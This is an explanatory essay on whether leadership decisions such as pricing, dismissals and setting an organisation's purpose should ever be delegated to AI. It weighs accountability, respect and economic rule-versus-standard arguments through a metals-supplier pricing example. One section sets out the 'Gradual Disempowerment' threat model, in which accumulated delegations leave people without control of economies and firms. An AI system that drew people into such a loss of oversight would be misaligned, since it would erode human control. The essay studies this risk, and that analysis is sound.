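# Should any leadership decisions never be delegated to AI? Fixed prohibitions and case-by-case limits

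## What it means to delegate a leadership decision to AI

Delegating a leadership decision to AI means giving a computer system the authority to make a decision that a manager, an executive or a board would otherwise make. This differs from asking the system for advice, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. The dispute is mostly about five tasks: setting an organisation's purpose, hiring and firing, allocating capital, pricing, and answering for results. Some people think AI should never take over some of these tasks, however good it becomes. Others would base each limit on measurements of how well AI performs, and change the limit when the measurements change.

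As of late 2026, the strongest AI agents, systems that take actions over many steps, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. These agents can work alone or in large teams. A firm can connect one to its customer records and email and let it send offers. Methods for keeping agents to their instructions are still imperfect.

### One price quote, four arrangements

A machine shop calls a metals supplier and asks for 117 pounds of aluminium, cut to size. The supplier stocks thousands of items, metal prices change daily, and there is no catalogue, so the salesperson has to name a price. This example is based on the practice of an American retailer studied in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2024). If the metal cost the firm $1.40 a pound and the salesperson quotes $2.19, the margin (price minus cost, divided by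 price) is 36 per cent, the median in the firm's records. Customers rarely haggle in this trade; they take the price or go elsewhere, and they accepted about 57 per cent of the quotes in the study. Some of the information the salesperson uses is in a database, such as the customer's past orders, but some is not. For example, a caller may let slip that the order is urgent, and an urgent buyer will often pay more.

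If AI only informs the decision, it shows the salesperson the cost of the metal, the day's price on the London Metal Exchange and perhaps an estimate of how likely the customer is to accept various prices. The salesperson still works out what price to quote.

If AI recommends, the software proposes a price, say $2.35, and the salesperson accepts, changes or ignores it. The retailer tested this in a randomised trial. The software had learned from each salesperson's past prices, a method known as judgmental bootstrapping, and emailed its price after the salesperson had entered one.

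When AI decides unless overridden, the machine shop gets the software's price unless the salesperson replaces it. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer thought the ideal set-up would be close to this, with the automated price as the default and salespeople watching for extreme cases. They settled for recommendations because a mistake could have immediately hurt the company's profits.

When AI alone sets the price of a machine shop's metal order, the shop receives the quote before anyone at the supplier has seen it. A manager may check a sample of quotes at the end of the week, but by then the shop has bought its metal, from this supplier or another. Sole reliance means acting on an AI output without human judgement, and lawmakers, including California's, have mostly aimed their restrictions at it.

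Delegation begins when the software's decision takes effect unless a person overrides it. If pricing software sends its price to the customer whenever nobody objects, the software has authority over the price, even though a person can still intervene.

Engineers have developed more detailed scales than this one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that a single scale hides differences in how far a designer automates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A quoting system, for example, might do all the analysis without choosing the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for present-day agents, according to whether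 the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

Their point that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, is more useful for this dispute. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a crude one can run unsupervised on a simple job. So a firm does not move from one arrangement to the next just because its software improves; someone has to decide to make the change.

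### Who may decide, and whose view prevails

The four arrangements describe who is allowed to decide, but they don't settle whose view wins in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board but often very little real authority.

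Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must pick a project. The boss learns what the projects would pay with probability *E*, and learning costs her effort. The subordinate learns with probability *e* and recommends his own favourite. An informed boss overrules him whenever she prefers something else. An uninformed boss approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blind would be worse. Her expected payoff is

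*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the profit from her own favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from his favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term covers the cases she approves without knowing better. In those cases, a share (1 − *E*)·*e* of the total, the subordinate has real authority and no formal authority at all.

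The quoting software can take the subordinate's place. Suppose a salesperson has time to work out an independent price for one quote in ten, and the software always has a proposal ready. Then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 1, and the software's price prevails on 90 per cent of quotes, each with the salesperson's approval. The firm gives up 4.5 per cent of the attainable profit if *α* is 0.95 and 36 per cent if *α* is 0.6, though the log of approvals could look much the same in both cases.

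In Aghion and Tirole's model, handing over formal authority encourages an employee to put more effort into finding good projects, because nobody can overrule them. The analogy is imperfect because software does not need this encouragement. The remaining trade-off is between the attention a firm saves and the control it loses. The things that weaken a boss's control in the model, including overload and urgency, are common on a busy sales desk.

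Real authority does not always pass to the AI, though. In the retailer's trial, salespeople accepted the recommended price or moved towards it in only about 19 per cent of quotes, probably partly because they had committed to a price before the email arrived. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader describes the reverse order, in which a recruiter opens a shortlist that AI has already ranked and then approves a candidate from it. The recruiter has the same formal authority as the salesperson but much less control over how the choice took shape.

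In the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), Alexandra Dobra-Kiel looks at an earlier stage of the decision, when options are chosen. In her example, a company is entering a new market, and AI has studied the trends and competitors and proposed a few strategic directions before the leadership team meets. The team can rigorously test three options without ever asking whether they were the right three. She offers an argument and an illustration, not measurements, but the example shows why "a person makes the final decision" can be true and still give an outsider very little information about how the decision was made.

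### Prediction and judgement

Economists who write about AI at work often divide a decision into prediction and judgement. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) defines prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes and judgement as assigning values to their consequences.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the formal version. A decision-maker picks an action *x* without knowing the state of the world *θ*, and the payoff is *u*(*x*, *θ*). A prediction improves the decision-maker's estimate of how likely each state is. In textbook decision theory, the decision-maker already knows *u* and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Agrawal and colleagues ask where *u* comes from. They use "judgement" to mean the effort of working out what each action would be worth in each state. In their example,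 a bank sees a card payment that may be fraudulent. Even with a probability of fraud, the bank can't decide what to do until it knows how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to pay a thief.

The same split applies to the aluminium quote. Suppose the software predicts a 60 per cent chance that the machine shop accepts $2.19 a pound and a 45 per cent chance that it accepts $2.50 (the figures are invented). The higher price looks better because its expected profit is just under 50 cents a pound, compared with about 47 cents at the lower price. But a customer who goes elsewhere today may not come back. If keeping the customer is worth more than about 14 cents a pound on top of this sale, the lower price is the better choice. With the same prediction, the right price depends on how much someone thinks a lasting customer is worth.

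The theory does not support a fixed rule that machines should predict and people should judge. Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume "only humans can do judgment", and they justified this by the state of AI when they wrote. The same three economists later divided judgement into spotting an opportunity to improve something and knowing which action suits a given situation, and they accepted that generative AI supplies some of both (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*). They still see one obstacle to full automation, which is that a firm that lets a system act alone has to specify the judgement in advance, and this makes the system brittle when the stakes are high.

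Pricing also shows how judgement can become a prediction problem. The retailer's software learned from almost 140,000 past pricing decisions in which salespeople had already considered, well or badly, things like the value of a loyal customer, so it could set prices without being told what that value was. A model can copy judgement in this way when a firm has made the same kind of decision thousands of times, but an organisation that sets its purpose once in a generation has no such record.

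### The two positions

The best-known statement of the case for fixed prohibitions comes from an IBM training page, supposedly from 1979. It says that nobody can hold a computer accountable, and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image of the page to a Twitter post from February 2017. The page had been found among the work papers of someone's father, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched the collection several times and could not find it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. The line may well be genuine, but the evidence for it is one image and one person's account, and there is no sign that it was ever company policy.

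The IBM page's argument needs a further premise, that whoever makes a management decision must be someone others can call to account. People who accept this premise want a bright-line rule, which prohibits delegating a whole class of decisions, such as dismissals, however well AI performs on them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued for limits of this sort a few years before the supposed date of the IBM page. People can also favour a bright-line rule for practical reasons. Performance may be hard to measure, and a rule that ignores it is easy to check and hard to evade by pointing to a good quarter's results.

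Supporters of case-by-case limits argue that people also decide badly, and that a ban does harm if the banned system would have done better. They want each limit to cover one kind of decision, rest on evidence, and be open to revision. For the metals supplier, this would mean knowing how often the software's prices lose money or customers, how often the salespeople's prices do, and how large the worst errors are. Feng and colleagues propose one tool for this approach, a certificate from an outside body that describes how autonomously an agent behaves.

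IBM's website now carries a version of this view. Bonderud's *AI decision-making* opens with the 1979 line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual" without mentioning that the original is missing. It ends by calling the limit "a moving target" that depends on risk, reward and probable outcomes. Guy Pearce, a consultant in the article, contrasts a lender's bad loan with a hospital queue in the wrong order, where an error could cause a death. But he also thinks AI cannot handle ethical dilemmas, which sounds much more like a fixed prohibition.

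Such mixtures are common and coherent. A board could forbid AI to dismiss anyone until the end of 2028 and commit to reviewing the evidence then. Until that date the rule is fixed, and managers cannot reopen it by pointing to a promising pilot. A firm could also permanently ban AI from firing people while changing its limits on AI pricing every quarter. Even without AI, the metals retailer treated orders of more than 8,000 pounds separately, and often a manager or fixed rules priced them. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer instead built a second model to decide, for each quote, whether the salesperson or the pricing software should set the price. It sent the more complex quotes to people. In that design, software sets the limit, which changes with the evidence.

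### A test for objections

Objections to delegation are often raised together. One way to separate them is to ask whether each would still apply if an AI made better decisions than people. Those that would still apply are arguments from principle, and the rest are arguments from performance, which stop applying once AI performance improves enough.

Yahnite (2026) makes both kinds of argument in *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*. Yahnite, a sales consultant to small and midsize businesses, describes a chief executive who came to a meeting with a chatbot's choice of software for finding customers. It did not suit the company's budget, and Yahnite recommended another product. This argument from performance is weak support for a permanent ban, since a better system, or the same one given the budget, might have picked the right product. Yahnite also claims that AI cannot take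 responsibility if a strategy destroys the business. This claim holds even if AI improves, because better strategies would make such disasters rarer without changing who can answer for them. It may still not justify a ban, since a firm might name a person to answer for what the AI does.

Richard Jolly, who teaches management at the Kellogg School, comes close to arguing purely from principle. In *Is This a Job for a Human or AI?*, Jolly (2026) asks leaders whether a task is one "whose value is that a human does it". If an employee ought to hear bad news from a person, a more eloquent machine is no improvement. But Jolly also says that AI does not really grasp what drives people, which is an argument about how well AI performs.

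A better AI system might partly address the worry about framing that Dobra-Kiel raises in her World Economic Forum article, by proposing a wider range of options. But she expects organisations to settle for the first plausible framing anyway, because looking for others takes effort, and better software would not remove that human tendency.

One weakness of the test is that "better" is clearer for some decisions than for others. For a price quote, it has a fairly clear meaning, such as more profit over a year without driving customers away. For a dismissal, its meaning is contested, since the firm and the employee may want different things from the decision. For an organisation's purpose, it may not make sense to ask which decision is better, because people need some idea of what the organisation is for before they can judge.

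## Arguments that some decisions must always stay with people

### Who answers for the decision

The argument on the IBM page is easier to assess with its missing premise written out:

1. Whoever makes a management decision must be someone whom others can blame, punish or make pay.
2. Nobody can do any of these things to a computer.
3. Therefore a computer must not make management decisions.

One argument from principle is that AI cannot be held accountable for its decisions, however well it performs. Pricing software that doubled a firm's profits would still have no money to pay damages and no career to lose.

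The philosopher James Moor considered the same problem in 1979, the year the IBM page supposedly dates from, and reached a different conclusion. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) wrote, "One cannot sue a computer," and so the people who use it remain responsible. They have to keep asking what the computer is competent to do, how anyone has shown this, and why it is better to use a computer than a person. If Moor is right, the first premise is too strong, because somebody must answer for a decision but that person need not have made it. Companies already work this way. If a salesperson at the metals supplier defrauds a customer, the customer can usually sue the supplier even if no manager knew, and a chief executive can lose her job over a decision she never saw. A firm that delegates pricing to software can answer for the prices in the same way.

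The literature on "responsibility gaps" challenges this reply. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this fails for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what they will do, and it is wrong to hold people responsible for what they could not predict. Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to stop using such machines. The alternative is to accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility do not bridge. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, and there is no point in punishing a machine that cannot suffer. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* uses the civilian example of a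 self-driving car that hits someone, and asks whether the gap exists at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats the gap as a matter of degree. The less people can control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible.

Separating payment from blame closes most of the accountability gap. Courts often make employers pay for wrongs that no manager could have foreseen, so an injured customer does not have to find a guilty person first. Blame is harder to place, but people can still blame a manager who lets an untested system dismiss staff, even if the manager had no idea whom it would dismiss. The gap remains when a carefully tested system still does something bizarre. A carefully chosen employee can also go wrong, but the firm can then blame that employee. The remaining gap may matter a great deal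 to someone who has lost a job by mistake, but it shrinks as AI becomes more predictable, so this part of the accountability argument depends on how well AI performs.

A more practical difficulty is that the person who answers for a decision may know very little about it. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the analysis into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the analyst's doubts may have disappeared along the way. Hill calls this "qualification attrition", but offers no data to test the theory. It implies that explainable software does not solve the problem, since warnings can still drop out later. However, an executive who does not understand how a model works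 may be well placed to approve its advice if the test results and known limits have reached her.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals, which would put a human referee in a similar position. AI would draft a ruling from the hearing transcript and documents, and the referee would sign or revise it. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed with the draft, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy, so a busy referee would have an incentive to sign.

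Yahnite, the sales consultant who argued that AI can't take responsibility for a failed strategy, wants boards to have a "named human owner" for every consequential AI project, with measurable criteria for continuing, changing or abandoning it. Hill's point suggests that the owner must also see the evidence behind the decisions, including the doubts. A firm can meet these demanding conditions and still let AI decide.

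### Choice and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT raised a different objection that would apply even if someone could always be held to account. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, often by turning the user's remarks into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The way people took to ELIZA made him an early critic of AI, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding, which a program can do by calculating, from choosing, which takes judgement. He used "judgement" more broadly than the economists, who use it to mean assigning values to outcomes. For him it included the wisdom and compassion that people acquire by living a human life.

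In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to the AI pioneer's hostile review of his book, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he could see no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. But because a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a person, he inferred that its intelligence must always be alien to ours in some human affairs, including those that judges and psychiatrists deal with. It might sometimes reach "correct" decisions there, but on grounds that nobody should be willing to accept. He concluded that people ought not to give computers these tasks.

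That is an argument from principle. The book also contains an argument from performance, in a line that The New Republic quotes: nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, so for now people should not give it work that requires wisdom. This second argument would no longer apply if someone found a way to make computers wise.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone in it can, and a computer that never gets an infection may be very good at choosing drugs to treat one. Moor's example was MYCIN, an early medical program with more than 200 rules. Experts found its recommended treatments acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Because experts disagree about such treatments, nobody can just count the right answers, as one could for someone betting on horses. Moor proposed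 judging the computer in these cases by its justifications, as one judges a professor's grading. A computer might one day justify a ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. This may never happen, but Weizenbaum had not shown that it was impossible.

The reply counters the claim that a computer's grounds must *always* be unacceptable. But a computer's justifications are harder to check now than in 1979. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its conclusions, whereas a language model can give reasons that differ from what led to its answer.

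Weizenbaum also objected to psychotherapy by machine on grounds other than competence. He opposed it even if it "cured" people, pointing out that lobotomy also cures certain disorders but harms the patient. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. This is an empirical claim, and there is a little evidence on it. *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), mentions Woebot, a chatbot therapist with between one and two million users, some of whom found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This is weak evidence against Weizenbaum's prediction, because these people had chosen to use Woebot and could feel comfortable with it while still losing some of their sense of themselves as people.

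Moor argued that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because we have no further goals by which to judge the result. This was his only fixed prohibition, and he wanted other limits to rest on evidence. He rejected rules that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, make better than computers do, or cannot override. Against the rule about overrides, he imagined computer-driven cars that save thousands of lives, except when passengers take over and crash.

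This argument from principle protects less of a company's strategy than it may seem to. Suppose the owners of the metals supplier want a steady income and a good name in the trade, and AI proposes that the firm stop taking small orders. Because the owners can judge the proposal by those two aims, Moor's rule lets them delegate the decision, but not the choice of the aims themselves. A charity's purpose is closer to what Moor had in mind, since it often states something the founders value for its own sake.

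### What a firm owes the person it dismisses

Suppose the metals supplier dismisses a warehouse worker. According to the argument from respect, the firm owes him a decision by someone who can grasp what it means to lose the job. On this view, AI cannot grasp this, however accurately it predicts the consequences, so the firm wrongs the worker by letting AI decide, even when the decision is correct. A second argument from principle, closely related to the first, concerns legitimacy. It holds that people have reason to accept a decision against them only if they could put their case to someone who could be moved by it.

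Solove and Matsumi (2023) take a similar view in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and criticise the common claim that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. Many governments seem to agree, at least in principle. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some right to have a person review important AI decisions.

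Huq doubts that a right to a human decision has any good general basis. He writes about decisions by the state, such as bail and welfare, not by private employers. People design and train all these systems, so a right to human involvement at any stage at all would add nothing. The right has to mean that a person looks at the case after the machine has classified someone.

Huq is not convinced that a human hearing would be more respectful. A claimant has to listen while a hurried and powerful stranger assesses her failings, and that official may dislike her or be prejudiced against her. An impersonal system would spare her that. Huq thinks the wish for a human listener may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that public preferences may shift towards AI in time. Saying that only a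 person can show mercy does not help either, because nobody has a right to mercy.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody caught the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that we should judge a right by its effect on everybody's cases, and that human review often makes decisions worse. Two studies found that when probation officers overrode risk scores, the predictions became less accurate. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. A right of appeal would also attract people with money and education, including some whom the machine had correctly refused. Huq would rather improve the data and the software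 for everyone.

The evidence on overrides is a serious problem for the argument that human review improves accuracy. But the probation studies concern predictions of reoffending, which researchers can later check. After a dismissal, there is often no comparable outcome to show who was right. Reviewing individual decisions is also compatible with correcting the software, since someone first has to discover that the software is wrong. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help with this.

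One of Huq's concessions matters more to employers than to welfare offices. It relies on an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90 per cent of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would probably have noticed if it were another colour. If the metals supplier dismissed the warehouse worker for theft because 90 per cent of people with his pattern of shifts and stock losses turned out to be thieves, staying honest would not have protected him. Dismissals on such grounds therefore give nobody a reason to be honest. Huq answers that most government uses of machine learning are predictions, which do not raise this problem, and that machines can use individual evidence too. Choosing whom to make redundant may well be a prediction,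 but dismissing someone for theft involves a finding about the past. The worker can demand evidence about himself on this basis, but AI might be able to assess that evidence.

Huq also notes that automation makes it easier for the state to use its powers, so it may use them more. For armed drones, he thinks this could justify keeping a person involved. Managers might likewise dismiss more people if they no longer had to face them. Whether that is a reason to keep a manager involved depends on whether the firm was dismissing too many people or too few.

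He makes an exception for decisions with an ethical component, because he did not expect machines to make them well in the foreseeable future. That argument depends on how well machines perform, and he made it in 2020, before language models could discuss an employee's circumstances at length, respond to objections and give reasons. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The machine decision would come from a system that people have trained on sound data and held to proper standards.

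The central claim of the argument from respect survives most of Huq's objections if understanding a loss means more than predicting and describing it. Someone who has lost a job, or could lose one, understands that loss in a way that a more accurate AI system may not. Whether a firm owes its employees a decision by such a person is a moral question that better AI would not settle. Those who think firms do owe this have a reason to rule out dismissals that rely solely on AI, but not AI advice, as long as a person hears the employee and can refuse to go ahead.

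### Ethical judgement in management

IMD's *The looming AI risk* (2026), by Faisal Hoque, Pranay Sanklecha and Paul Scade, would reserve many more management decisions for people than dismissals alone. In its example, a manager who has to give an employee critical feedback considers the employee's need to hear the truth, his mood that day, their future relationship and how the rest of the team will react. These things have no common scale, so weighing them takes judgement rather than calculation. Such decisions are also ethical, because they affect people's lives. The article concludes that people must make them, because ethical choices "cannot and should not be outsourced to algorithms".

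The article offers more support for "cannot", which is a claim about performance, than for "should not", which is a claim about principle. But the lack of a common scale doesn't show that only people can weigh the considerations. The metals retailer's software learned some of the salespeople's judgement from their past prices, without anyone writing down a formula for it. A language model can use words to weigh an employee's mood against the need for honesty, and researchers can test how well it does.

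The principle covers too much. The article applies the IBM line to "any decision that affects human lives", yet accepts that machines can take over scheduling. A shift rota can determine whether a parent can collect a child from school, so by this principle it should stay with a person too.

The article's main example is Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that an algorithm there flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match a list of approved procedures, and that the company's doctors approved the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused more than 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about 20 hours at that speed. Cigna already had doctors making the final decision, as the argument requires, but this did little to help patients. The case better supports the article's practical advice to give managers time to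 think, real authority to override the software, and appraisals that consider the quality of their decisions as well as their speed.

The article also lists three duties of middle managers. They must take responsibility for the policies they apply, recognise cases that a policy was not written to cover, and act as the organisation's conscience by speaking up about what its policies do to people. Good AI might become better than managers at spotting unusual cases, and it could also report harm. But managers can also refuse to take part. A firm that depends on its managers has to take their refusal seriously, but it has less reason to do so once it can run without them.

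### When sensible delegations add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this thought about dependence to whole societies. Their argument has six steps, but its core is shorter:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot function without people's work and thought.
2. AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the need for people.
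3. Competition pushes every organisation to delegate, and those that refuse lose out to those that don't.
4. Therefore people could permanently lose control of these systems, even if each delegation made sense and no AI system ever set out to seize power.

In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Workers can strike and customers can boycott because firms need them. If AI does the work, wages fall and people have less to spend, so strikes and boycotts put less pressure on firms. Companies that profit from this change can use their money to influence governments and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

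This might also happen inside one firm, such as the metals supplier. It delegates pricing to AI after a successful trial, then purchasing, then customers' credit limits, and each step raises profits. Meanwhile it stops training people to do these jobs. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and they expect it to begin before AI has taken over the work. Yahnite has noticed something similar in sales, where AI is taking over the routine tasks that used to teach junior staff how customers think. After ten years, the metals supplier's managers may still have the formal authority to take pricing back, but nobody there will know how to price aluminium.

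The accumulation argument is an argument from principle, and it gets stronger as AI improves, because a firm then loses more by not delegating. This makes it awkward for supporters of case-by-case limits. A firm that looked only at measured performance would see nothing wrong, because each measurement would support delegating the next decision.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives mechanisms for this more than measurements, and the chain of events it describes could break at several points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held since *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025. The prediction that institutions will fail to respond is more doubtful, since a government could tax the profits of AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people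 might live well on such payments, but they call this outcome "relative disempowerment" because people would have less and less say over what the economy is for.

The argument also poorly suits a ban adopted by a single firm. If competition works as Kulveit and colleagues describe, a firm that leaves pricing to people will eventually fail, and its rivals will delegate anyway. Only a limit that also binds competitors, through law or agreement, would make much difference. The argument doesn't give a reason to reserve any particular decision for people, because the combined effect of many ordinary quotes, purchases and hires matters more than any one of them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

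### Bans, named people and failed arguments

Two of these arguments support a ban on delegating particular decisions. Moor's rule forbids people to let AI choose their ultimate aims, but lets them delegate strategy once they have settled those aims. The argument from respect supports a ban on dismissals by AI alone, if one accepts that employees are entitled to a decision from someone who understands the loss. Huq's objections show that human review will not reliably make these decisions more accurate, so supporters of the ban should be prepared to accept some extra mistakes.

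Accountability requires a named person and a firm that can pay for harm. Naming someone achieves little if that person sees only a summary or has one second for each case, so they also need the evidence, enough time and the power to stop the system. If these conditions are met, the IBM page's conclusion that a computer must never make a management decision no longer follows.

Two of the arguments fail to justify a permanent ban. Weizenbaum never showed that a computer's reasons must always be unacceptable, and the IMD article's principle would forbid even the scheduling software that the article endorses. Weizenbaum's fear that machines harm people's view of themselves deserves more attention, but it justifies limits only case by case, where there is evidence of that harm.

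The accumulation argument supports a limit on how much a whole economy delegates to AI. Naming a responsible person for each decision would not be enough to enforce that limit, because each person could have good reasons to approve the next delegation.

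## Economic models of when a fixed ban beats a limit that moves

A ban on delegating a decision to AI takes little work to write, but the firm gives up whatever the AI would have saved. A limit that rests on evidence requires someone to collect that evidence, and to collect it again when the software changes. Economists modelled this kind of choice, mostly for lawmakers and employers, long before anyone thought of delegating pricing to a language model. Their models compare costs and benefits, so they are little help with arguments from principle, such as those about what a firm owes a person it dismisses.

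### Writing a limit and applying it

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing a law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what counted as excessive. Rules usually take more work to write because lawmakers have to find out beforehand which speeds are dangerous, while standards take more work to apply because drivers and courts have to judge the speed each time.

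The better choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. If a rule costs *R* to write and *a* to apply once, and a standard costs *S* to write and *b* to apply once, the rule is cheaper over *n* cases when

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*b* − *a*)

Suppose the metals supplier from the earlier example could spend $20,000 working out a rule for which quotes its software may price, and then $5 of a clerk's time sorting each quote. Alternatively, a manager could consider each quote as it arrives, for $45 each. The rule is cheaper after 500 quotes. For a decision that comes up twice a decade, such as choosing between two takeover targets, the firm should consider the case when it arises.

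A rule in Kaplow's sense need not be a ban, so this is not necessarily an argument for banning AI from common decisions. "Software may price orders under 8,000 pounds" is a rule, just as "software may never set a price" is. Kaplow also separates how simple a law is from when someone decides what it requires. The frequency of a decision is a reason to research it early, and the research may well support letting AI make it. A firm that bans AI pricing without doing any research has a rule that took little effort to write but forbids the good uses along with the bad ones.

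### What a test is worth

The same reasoning applies to testing an AI system before giving it authority. In this example, with invented figures, people's errors cost a firm $500 per decision on average. Nobody knows yet how good the AI is. With probability 0.8 its errors would cost $300 per decision, and with probability 0.2 they would cost $1,200. The average is

0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $1,200 = $480

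so delegating without a test saves $20 per decision on average, with one chance in five of losing $700 per decision instead.

A perfect test would tell the firm which kind of AI it has. The firm would then delegate only to the good kind, saving $200 with probability 0.8, or $160 per decision on average. If the test costs $50,000, the expected savings in the first year, compared with leaving everything to people, are:

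| Policy | 1,000 decisions a year | 100 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | $0 | $0 |
| Delegate without a test | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Test, then delegate if the AI is good | $110,000 | −$34,000 |

At 1,000 decisions, the test is clearly the best choice. At 100, it costs far more than it could save in a year, so the firm has to choose between a ban and delegating without a test. Delegating is better by $2,000 on average but has a one-in-five chance of losing $70,000. Many firms would pay $2,000 to avoid that risk, so it is reasonable to ban delegation without testing the AI, even though the AI is probably better than the staff.

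The test is worth its cost once a firm makes about 313 decisions a year if the alternative is a ban, or about 357 if the alternative is blind delegation. A firm with only 100 decisions a year could still recover the cost if the result stayed valid for four years. Four years is optimistic, since suppliers often replace their models sooner and a test of the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Real tests are also imperfect, and a price trial may need a very large sample to tell two good pricing methods apart.

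### Losses too rare to find

If each AI decision in the example also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million loss that people would never cause, the average cost rises by $500 per decision. Even the good AI then costs $800, against $500 for people. At 1,000 decisions a year, the firm would expect one such loss per decade, so a one-year trial would probably include none and make the AI look excellent.

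To rule out a fault this frequent with 95 per cent confidence, the firm needs so many clean trials in a row that the fault would have shown itself 95 per cent of the time:

(1 − 1/10,000)^*n* ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* of about 30,000, or thirty years of the firm's decisions. Even that many would not show that delegation saves the firm money. The good AI saves $200 per decision, so the firm comes out ahead only if the disaster happens less than once in 25,000 decisions, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 75,000 trials without a disaster.

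In this situation, a ban beats a limit that depends on evidence, because the evidence won't arrive in time. The firm might get evidence sooner from a shadow test, in which the software makes decisions on tens of thousands of past or invented cases and nobody carries them out. A shadow test would catch a quote of two cents a pound, but not a price that looks normal and later leads to a lawsuit.

Often, though, a firm can limit the size of a disaster instead of proving that it won't happen. If the supplier's order system blocks software from selling more than $50,000 of metal on one quote, the most it can lose by giving the metal away is $50,000. The same 1-in-10,000 chance then costs an average of $5 per decision, and the good AI still saves $195. A ban is hard to justify when a cap works this well, but some decisions, such as selling the company to a rival, can't be tried with a small amount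 first.

### Discretion within bounds

The standard theory of such caps comes from Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In the model, a boss has a subordinate who knows more than she does but has slightly different aims. She cannot pay him to share her aims, so she can influence him only by choosing which decisions he may make.

In a common textbook version, the best decision is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the subordinate sees *θ*, and he would like to choose *θ* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. The boss loses the square of the distance between the decision and *θ*. If she lets him choose freely, she loses *b*² every time. She can do better with a ceiling *c*. He will choose the ceiling itself whenever *θ* is above *c* − *b*, so she should set the ceiling equal to the average *θ* in those cases:

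*c* = (1 + *c* − *b*) / 2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*

The ceiling falls as the subordinate's bias, *b*, grows. Once *b* reaches one half, the boss does best to allow only one decision, ½, whatever the subordinate knows. The best rule in this model can therefore range from full discretion to none, but removing all discretion is best only when the subordinate's aims are very far from the boss's.

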